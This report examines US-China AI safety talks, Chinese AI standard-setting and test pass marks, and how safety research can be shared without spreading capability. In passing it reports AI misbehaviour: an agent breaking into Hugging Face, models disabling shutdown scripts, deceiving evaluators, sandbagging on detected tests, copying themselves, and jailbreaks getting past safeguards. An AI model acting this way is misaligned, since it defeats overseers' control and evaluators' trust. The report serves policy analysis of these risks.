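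Trump's dislike of regulation could weaken the channel from the American side. He told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that held back its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he had said he was avoiding new guardrails to preserve the American lead. Governments can exchange warnings without strict rules on what companies may build, so his position is compatible with the channel up to a point. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so if companies report accidents late or selectively, its warnings will also be late or incomplete.

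Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side had raised concerns about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models, according to ThePrint. Americans usually make this kind of complaint about China. The Chinese have some reason to worry, because Mythos and the OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face's systems both came from American companies.

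### Expert dialogues and their influence

Experts began discussing AI before the governments did and continued during the gap in government talks. The best known of these unofficial, or track II, dialogues on safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. Its conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University.

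At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories included Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu (now Z.ai). In Venice that September, participants called for international arrangements for AI emergencies, including incident reporting. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

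The Venice proposal resembles the AI incident channel that the governments agreed on two years later, but many others had made similar suggestions by then. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, by aisafetychina, quotes a Tsinghua scholar who proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents as one of several narrow subjects for the new talks. On 23 September 2026, after Bessent had made his proposal to He, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared alerts or incident reporting. The White House also had its other crisis lines as an example. The experts may have made the idea familiar, but there is no public evidence that they put it on the agenda.

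Similar wording does not show where an idea began. Roytburg notes that Xi's September remark about human control closely echoed what Bengio and others had told the Security Council a day earlier. But a committee advising the Chinese government had already used the Chinese phrase in a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021, before the International Dialogues on AI Safety existed. The committee's head, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, later signed the Beijing red lines. When the same people advise a government and attend unofficial meetings, ideas can travel in both directions.

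The Lima statement has a clearer origin in US policy. The US government wrote human control over nuclear decisions into its nuclear policy in 2022, then encouraged other nuclear powers to make the same commitment. Experts from both countries had also discussed the idea, which may have helped Chinese officials get used to it.

The Brookings Institution and Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua have run another dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. Retired officers and former officials take part alongside technical experts. Its founding leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The dialogue has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The governments now need a similar glossary to decide what counts as an incident, and the experts have practice in finding English and Chinese definitions that both sides can accept.

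Company staff have joined some of the unofficial talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments. They could not negotiate for anyone, but such employees would probably know about a serious accident before any official did. Neither government has said how employees' warnings would reach the incident channel.

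## How China writes its AI standards

The Chinese government has regulated AI at home in far more detail than it has discussed AI with the United States. Much of that detail is in technical standards. For example, a regulation may require a company to assess a chatbot before releasing it, and a standard then specifies how many questions the company should ask the chatbot and what share of the answers must be acceptable.

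### Kinds of standard and their force

| Kind | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council or a body it authorises | Nobody may sell a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract relies on it |
| Industry standard | A ministry | Voluntary |
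| Association standard | An industry association | Voluntary |
| Company standard | The company | Applies to its own products |
| Technical document or practice guide | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | None in law, though regulators can rely on it |

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) sets the rules for the two kinds of national standard. The government may make a standard mandatory to protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or to meet basic needs of economic and social administration. China already has at least one mandatory AI standard, the Standardization Administration's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025.

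China is also developing AI standards below the national level. In its March 2025 draft plan for industry standards, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put AI first among the emerging industries. Kuaishou, a short-video company, led the drafting of an association standard on generative AI and intellectual property. The standard's drafting notes list dozens of co-drafters, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and several law firms. SAC can later turn a successful association standard into a national one.

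A "recommended" standard in China can be less optional than the word suggests. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, companies offering public services that could influence opinion must assess the safety of those services and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) instructed companies to use its methods for that assessment and submit the results when they registered. It was only a technical document, with no legal force of its own, but a company that ignored it would presumably have had trouble registering.

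TC260 can also produce technical documents quickly. It took comments on the first draft of this one for two weeks, from 11 to 25 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 basic requirements for security of generative artificial intelligence services*. A national standard normally gets at least 60 days. The committee can then use the quicker document as a first version of a national standard. For example, it had a practice guide on labelling AI content in 2023, two years before the mandatory labelling standard took effect.

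### The committees and the institutes behind them

SAC manages the whole system but leaves most of the writing to others. It sets up the technical committees, decides which fields each one covers, approves projects and issues recommended standards. For a mandatory standard, the government department responsible for the subject applies for the project and organises the drafting, which it usually entrusts to a technical committee.

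TC260 writes these standards for the CAC, and by April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security. That spring it set up a dedicated AI working group, WG9. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports that TC260 announced the group on 20 March and began recruiting member organisations. WG9 first met less than two weeks later, during a TC260 conference in Zhuhai, and already had 89 members. These figures come from *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

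English sources call WG9 either the AI safety group or the AI security group, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either. The titles of the standards have the same ambiguity, so a document called "security requirements" may deal mostly with what a chatbot tells its users.

Two other committees work on AI. One is a national subcommittee that mirrors the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It held its second conference of 2025 in December, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The other belongs to MIIT. SESEC reports that MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told the committee's members that standards work should be "fast, superior, and strong". MIIT and the CAC want somewhat different things from an AI standard, because MIIT's main job is to help industry grow, while the CAC is responsible for what people can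 see online.

Their rivalry goes back several years. In early 2022, Biometric Update's *Chinese regulators vying to be the hub of control over AI*, drawing on work by the Carnegie Endowment, reported that the CAC wanted rules requiring recommendation services to explain some decisions to users. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, preferred technical tools and had published a document on facial recognition. When departments disagree over a standard, SAC tries to mediate, and if it fails, the dispute goes to a coordinating body under the State Council.

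The division between the ministries is less clear inside TC260. Its secretariat is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), an MIIT body that DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* calls the main player in information technology standards. An MIIT institute therefore runs the committee that writes AI standards for the CAC. This may limit open conflict, since CESI's staff have reason to keep both sides satisfied. The two regulators can also work together. MIIT and the Communist Party's cyberspace office (the CAC under another name) were among the issuers of the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a plan for AI standards across the industry.

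### From proposal to publication

A national standard goes through seven steps:

1. **Proposal.** A government department, company, association or individual citizen can suggest a standard. Officials or a technical committee judge whether it is necessary and feasible.
2. **Project approval.** The application must already include a draft text. A specialist review body assesses it, the public normally has at least 30 days to comment, and SAC then issues a project plan or explains its refusal.
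3. **Working-group draft.** A drafting group revises the text. It also writes an explanatory note that covers test results, similar foreign standards and its handling of serious objections.
4. **Public comment.** This normally lasts at least 60 days. China must also notify the World Trade Organization of mandatory drafts.
5. **Expert review.** The technical committee examines the revised draft at a meeting. Where no committee exists, a panel of at least 15 experts does so, and if they vote, three-quarters must approve.
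6. **Approval.** The review body checks the file. SAC approves recommended standards, and the State Council or a body it authorises approves mandatory ones.
7. **Publication and revision.** Companies get a transition period. Within five years, officials or the committee must decide whether to keep, revise or repeal the standard.

Drafters may not take part in the expert review, which gives the committee some independence from them. But the rule does not mention their employers, so someone from the same company could presumably sit on the committee.

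A recommended standard should take no more than 18 months from project plan to submission for approval, and a mandatory one no more than 24. SAC can extend these limits by six and twelve months respectively. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists 84 open projects, with 28 in drafting, 13 at public comment, 7 under review and 36 awaiting approval. Some projects take much longer than the limits allow. A recommended standard on the supply chain of critical infrastructure was still under review although its project number dates from 2019. Another, on opening public data, dates from 2023 and had only reached public comment.

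Much of a standard's content is settled before its official development period begins, because applicants must submit a draft to get a project approved. China's separate committee for data standards has a stricter procedure, which requires at least three member organisations to apply together with a fairly mature draft. TC260 may apply different rules, but its technical documents serve a similar purpose. By the time TC260 proposes a national standard, companies may already have been using an earlier version for months.

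### The generative AI standard, from 2023 to 2025

The basic security requirements for generative AI services show how much can still change after that. TC260 published a first draft in October 2023 and issued the finished technical document on 29 February 2024. On 28 April its secretariat briefed companies on a national version and invited them to try it. The companies would assess themselves, with training and advice from a technical support group. SESEC noted that the new draft contained no major changes.

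The public draft is dated 17 May 2024. SAC issued the final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The technical document took less than five months from first draft to publication, and the national standard followed fourteen months later. Companies then had six months to prepare.

Both finished versions list the organisations that drafted them. In the totals below, state-owned telecom operators count as companies and the Shanghai AI laboratory counts as a state institute.

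| Drafting organisations | Technical document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 | 23 |
| Universities | 8 | 8 |
| State institutes, laboratories and agencies | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 41 |

Chinese standards usually name the lead drafter first. Both versions list CESI first, followed by CNCERT, the national centre for responding to network emergencies. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft both. The universities include Zhejiang, Fudan and Tsinghua, and the companies that worked on both versions include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and MiniMax. DeepSeek joined for the national standard, while Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime appear only in the technical document.

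The individual drafters changed less than the list of companies might suggest. More than half of the 60 people named in the technical document also worked on the national standard, and Yao Xiangzhen is listed first on both. A fairly small group of specialists therefore worked on the text from beginning to end, although dozens of organisations are named on it.

Junhua Zhu (2024), in *China's approach to AI standardisation*, describes the Chinese system as guided by the state but led by companies, with the state starting the process, supporting it in the middle and supervising it later. The drafting lists only partly fit that description. Companies made up about half of the technical document's drafters and a somewhat larger share of the national standard's, but a state institute led the work on both. Companies may well have more control over standards for AI system compatibility than over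 standards a regulator will use to decide which services can launch.

The main provisions stayed the same throughout. All the versions use the same list of 31 risks, and the recommended size of the test question banks did not change between the two finished documents. The differences lie elsewhere:

| Provision | Technical document, Feb 2024 | Public draft, May 2024 | National standard, April 2025 |
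|---|---|---|---|
| Take care over AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself | Yes | No | No |
| Build only on outside models that the developer has registered | Yes | No | No |
| Assess the supply chain for chips and software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suspend users who keep entering banned material | After three times in a row or five in a day | After a number the company sets | After a number the company sets |
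| Inspect the model regularly for hidden backdoors | No | No | Yes |
| Special rules for models that run on a user's own device | No | No | Yes |
| Test methods | Part of the requirements | In a reference appendix | In a much longer reference appendix |

In the passage on deception and self-copying, TC260 also told companies to focus on the risk that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 removed the passage before the national draft went out for public comment, so the removal was not a response to those comments. It gives no reason in any of the three texts. It may have dropped the passage because it told companies to be careful without giving them anything to measure, which would make the passage hard to keep in a standard that assessors have to apply clause by clause.

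The supply chain clause lasted longer. Under it, companies were to focus on whether their supply would be continuous and stable. The clause was not in the first draft of October 2023, appeared in February 2024 and was gone from the final standard. Chinese developers that depended on American chips could hardly have promised a stable supply under American export controls, which may be why the drafters dropped it.

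Some changes loosened the standard and others tightened it. Moving the test methods to an appendix gave companies more freedom, but the drafters put one important threshold back into the main text: at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks. They also added the backdoor inspections and rules for models on phones and laptops. Lenovo and the phone maker Oppo joined the drafting group for the national version and may well have worked on the rules for these devices, though the lists do not show who wrote what.

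These late additions and removals suggest that a standard is not entirely settled before its project begins. The testing method was fixed early, but drafters could still add a whole section after the public had commented. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the final standard, says it gives much more detail on good practice than the draft did. The centre also doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating their models so fast.

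### Standards in preparation in late 2026

GB/T 45654 covers services that generate text, images, audio and video for the public. It was not written for agents that act on a user's behalf. The CAC has therefore proposed a mandatory standard on the basic security of agents. It would cover an agent's permissions and tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown.

Some participants at the Zhuhai meeting doubted that the agent standard should be mandatory. According to SESEC, they objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. SAC approved the project anyway. Its notice of 27 June 2026 gives the drafters 18 months, which would take them to the end of 2027. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, leads the work with CESI and CNCERT. The notice also covers 28 other mandatory standards,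 on products such as heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs, but the agent standard is the only one for which SAC ordered an English version.

AI can change a lot in eighteen months, so the drafters will have to choose between precise rules that may be out of date when they take effect and general rules that leave more to the assessor's judgment. TC260 could fill the gap with a technical document, as it did for generative AI.

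A second mandatory standard covers chatbots that imitate human companions. The CAC published draft regulations on these services in December 2025 and final ones in April 2026, while TC260 worked on the technical requirements. WG9's leaders expected the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027, after substantial changes to match the final regulations. Even after the regulations were final, participants were still debating how to protect children, how to prevent excessive reliance on the chatbot and how users could delete its memory of them.

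WG9 has also taken on a growing number of recommended standards. It considered eight new proposals at its first meeting, including one on the security of large models in government, according to the meeting's agenda. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at WG9's second meeting, held in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. TC260's project list for April included a method for grading AI applications by risk and guidelines on the use of AI by minors, both at the drafting stage. Another TC260 working group was considering how agents should handle data.

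The State Council's 2026 legislative agenda includes faster work on a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. If that law required companies to follow particular standards, a recommended standard could become binding without going through the procedure for mandatory standards.

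## What China's AI standards require and how they treat severe risks

The recommended standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, gets most of its force from registration with the CAC. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a safety assessment but include no test. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a commentary on an early draft, describes TC260's requirements as a supporting document that gives the measures practical detail.

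TC260 says in its introduction that the final standard is meant partly to support registration, testing and evaluation. It also offers the standard to regulators and outside assessors as a reference, so officials reviewing an application will probably look for the same numbers the company tried to meet. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, when companies were still using the earlier technical document.

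### The tests and their pass marks

TC260 lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, concern higher-stakes services, such as medical information.

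| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | 10% of the company's own inspection records | No source used if over 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
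| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

These figures are in the reference appendix, except for the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass mark for answers. A company could in principle justify using a different method, but one in a hurry to launch has little reason to try.

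The privacy check is stricter on paper than anything in the table. The assessor draws 4,000 random items from the training data, and the company fails if even one contains personal information that it has neither the person's consent nor another legal basis to use. Few developers who train on text from the web could pass honestly, so officials presumably don't enforce the check strictly.

To test the model's answers, the company or its assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the assessor can choose the subjects of the rest. Assessors mark the answers before any filter alters them, which makes the test harder to pass than a test of the finished service.

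A separate bank contains at least 500 questions that a model should answer. They cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, beliefs and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects like gender and health. Without these questions, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

### A model that fails twice

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Human reviewers judge 930 of 1,000 answers clean, and the software classifies 915 of 1,000 as clean. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent. It has passed every test so far.

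It then refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7 percent, when the limit is 15 questions. Missing one requirement makes the whole assessment of the model's output non-compliant, so the engineers retrain the chatbot to be less cautious. It now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it refuses only 282 of the harmful ones, three fewer than it needs, and fails again. The company has to teach the model to tell the two sets of questions apart, because making it more cautious or more permissive across the board won't fix the problem.

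The 90 percent pass mark is an average over all the questions, so a model can pass while failing every question on a topic that has few of them. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in a bank are about trade secrets, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. This may be tolerable for trade secrets, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, where one useful answer could be enough.

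### What the tests leave out

The tests mainly measure whether a chatbot produces political or other prohibited content. Three-quarters of the 1,130 compulsory questions concern "socialist core values" or discrimination. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. An assessor could include such questions under terrorism, national security or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but does not have to.

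The standard also has no test for a model that deceives its developers, copies itself or resists being shut down. TC260 had dropped its short passage on deception and self-copying by May 2024. The final standard requires companies to look for hidden backdoors and monitor for attacks on the model, but these measures protect against people who attack the model, not against the model itself.

Testing one answer at a time also works poorly for agents. Zhong Yan made this point in July 2026 on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, after OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that the whole task may be unsafe even if every sentence is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined.

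### Severe risks in other Chinese documents

Chinese institutions have written about these dangers elsewhere, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 has published three versions of a governance framework. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that CAICT helps run, has collected promises from companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have written a framework for managing frontier risks (severe risks from the most advanced models).

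| Document | Binding | Measurable | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 frameworks 1.0 (2024) and 2.0 (2025) | No | Hardly, since they mainly describe risks and remedies | Indirectly, as background for standards |
| TC260 framework 3.0 (2026) | No, but regulators can use it as a yardstick | Partly, through principles for grading risks | Too early to tell |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (2024) | No | No, they set no danger thresholds | Little public evidence |
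| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (2025) | No | Yes, it has thresholds | Yes, by the laboratory itself |
| TC260 standard on agents (in drafting) | Yes, once in force | Not yet known | No |

TC260 does not appear to have issued a national standard in 2026 that sets a pass mark for any frontier risk. The agent standard comes closest because of its planned rules on shutdown, but it is still being drafted.

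### How the governance framework changed

In its first framework, from September 2024, TC260 said that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. It listed this as a future problem, under ethics. In the second version, a year later, it included the danger that AI would make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. It also warned that open-source models, which anyone can download, make misuse spread more easily (Knight and Singer, "America and China Can Make AI Safer," *Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

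The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies, one of them the CAC's data and technology centre.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present risk as well as a distant one. It lists several such behaviors as ordinary defects of models, which may obtain system access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse after detecting a test. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may fail to predict or control where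 this leads.

These passages also cast doubt on the registration tests. If a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, its score on a bank of typical test questions is a less reliable guide to how it will behave with real users. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, but it attributes its examples to industry reports rather than its own testing.

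The remedies are more general. TC260 wants safety measures to match a risk grade, which depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. It has added an appendix on managing agents and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. It also lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the risks to AI safety, which American officials are unlikely to accept as a subject for safety cooperation.

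Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but that a regulator can use it like a ruler to measure a company. That could matter a good deal in China, where companies depend on the same regulator for permission to operate. But such assessments need measurable criteria, and an official would find it much easier to fail a company for a 7 percent refusal rate than for poor control of self-improvement.

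### What companies and laboratories have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. They did not say what test results would lead them to withhold a model. Zhipu had gone further in Seoul in May 2024, when it joined Western developers in promising to define the risks it would consider intolerable.

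The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 sets two thresholds for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an unacceptable danger. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

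The laboratory tried this out on 18 language models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-copying, collusion between models, and AI research beyond human control. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models did so for deception or self-copying. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

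That finding is cautious, since a model that answers difficult questions about pathogens may still be of little use to a novice doing lab work. But the registration tests include no measurement of this kind. Zhou Bowen heads both the laboratory and TC260's AI working group, so the people who write the standards know that such tests exist.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's closest equivalent to the British and American government AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency, and its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT.

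The Association has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model or delay a launch, and any testing depends on its members' own staff and computers. Its strength is that several of its experts advise the government and also take part in the unofficial dialogues with foreigners. Knight and Singer suggest bringing these experts into talks with the United States, since they understand the technology and are close to the government without being officials. They could explain Chinese tests to an American counterpart, but they couldn't promise that a Chinese company would run the tests.

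### Whether China can measure catastrophic risk

Knight and Singer wrote in April 2026 that China "lacks the same technical infrastructure to measure and minimize catastrophic risks" as the United States. China does have some tools, and the same article cites the Shanghai laboratory's tests. Even earlier, in December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that a Meta model had made working copies of itself in 50 percent of trials and an Alibaba model in 90 percent. Two of the team, Pan Xudong and Yang Min, seem to have helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, which has no test for self-copying.

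Work on frontier risks continued after the first Shanghai study. In late 2025, Concordia AI began publishing regular comparisons of these risks in models from Chinese and foreign companies. In February 2026, the Shanghai laboratory updated its tests with harder cyberattack scenarios and experiments on agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools.

The comparison with the United States is stronger. Knight and Singer describe a layered American system in which developers test their own models, independent evaluators check them, and a government centre can draw on both. China has capable evaluators but much less of the surrounding system. The Shanghai study covered 18 models, while China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Researchers who test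 a model only after its release also can't prevent that release.

American government tests point to the same gap. Knight and Singer report that common tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. DeepSeek released that model before GB/T 45654-2025 took effect, so the result does not prove that the standard fails. But the standard has no separate pass mark for resisting such tricks, so a company can meet all its numerical requirements without showing that its safeguards withstand a determined user.

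By late 2026, Chinese researchers could measure many of these risks about as directly as outside researchers can anywhere, but China had no rule requiring companies to submit to the measurements and act on the results.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, Qing wrote. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. (Some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean only a burst of progress.)

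Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, so it was not one editor's slip.

Chinese officials were apparently willing to discuss AI's risks to human survival in their own documents while rejecting the way Americans talked about them. When American AI researchers warned of human extinction in September, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported. But TC260 released its third framework the same week, which promised timely action against risks to human survival and development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese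 policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

Much of the essay's language on safety comes from Xi. In July he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. TC260 copied this wording into its framework two months later, and Qing used it again in November, so it is established policy. The language about a threat to survival is less settled in official usage, and an essay in a party journal can be used to test a phrase without committing any ministry to it.

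Qing's proposals are also much milder than the warning. The essay calls for shared tools to detect risks, room for industry to experiment and respect for each country's choice of rules. It recommends that rival powers start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down or to test models for the dangers the essay describes. Chinese companies don't seem to have read it as an order to stop, either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

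A more practical complaint in Qing's essay is that governments have no common rules on which software flaws to report, at what threshold and to whom. Qing writes that this delayed the response in 2026 to flaws in widely used open-source models. The AI incident channel has the same problem, so Chinese officials who want to agree on a reporting threshold can now cite an essay in the party's own journal. The essay is still weaker evidence of policy than a pass mark for severe risks in the agent standard would be.

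## Which AI safety work can be shared without giving away capability

If TC260's drafters wanted a pass mark for severe risks in the agent standard, they could borrow tests that foreign evaluators have already published. The methods that make a model pass would be much harder to borrow. Developers keep many of them secret, partly because the same methods can make a model more useful.

### How safety work adds capability

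Capability spillover, the gain in general ability that can come with safety work, is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer trains a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, the chatbot learns to refuse. People also prefer clear answers that follow the instructions, so the same training makes the chatbot better at ordinary work. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

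The technique also works for any set of values. RAND's analysts point out that a developer can use it to train a model to support freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

They describe two less direct kinds of spillover. Testing whether a model can hack requires a set of hacking tasks and a way to mark them, and a developer could use the same tasks to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs were no safer, but they were useful to developers with little computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

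Researchers have proposed ways to measure how much safety work also improves general ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this spillover "capabilities externalities" and recommends that researchers report any gain in general ability next to the gain in safety. Even work on truthfulness may add ability, since a model that makes fewer false statements is more useful for almost everything. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the idea to safety tests and recommends publishing how closely scores on a new test follow general ability. If the most capable models always score highest, the test may mostly be measuring capability.

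Such a figure would help officials choose subjects for joint work, but it covers only what a test measures. A government also needs to know what its rival could learn from the test. Scores on a chemical weapons test might have little to do with general ability, but the questions could still contain information that nobody should pass on.

### The four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation between rivals by four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. The second can happen without the first. If American companies already use a technique and Chinese companies do not, sharing it would not improve the best models but would reduce the American lead.

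They then rate four areas of research in which cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters.

| Area | Advances the best AI | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
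| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident or what a company should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They are the safest work to share because writing them mostly means organizing existing knowledge. The main danger is that governments and companies will use the negotiations to promote their own interests, as they often do when negotiating standards. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent described the planned government talks as being about "AI protocols", though he may have meant something different by the term.

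Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The two sides can agree beforehand what to check, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on the resolution of the cameras. This makes spillover unlikely, but an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its owner protects it. A rival that helps write the checking software could also hide a flaw in it that later lets the rival fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

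Evaluations are harder to share because a good evaluator knows how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons also requires specialist knowledge that governments guard. Joint testing may require one side to give the other access to its model.

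Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. A rival could use computers meant for safety experiments to train a dangerous model. Some software is much less risky to share, such as Inspect, the British government's publicly downloadable tool for running tests.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure, but they do not recommend avoiding the harder two. They do not rank the four areas further, although their ratings would put protocols first. The ratings are their own judgements, and they deliberately left the benefits of each area for later work. Some areas may be safe to share partly because they offer little yet. For instance, methods for proving that a large language model meets a specification are still badly underdeveloped.

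### Documents and former officials

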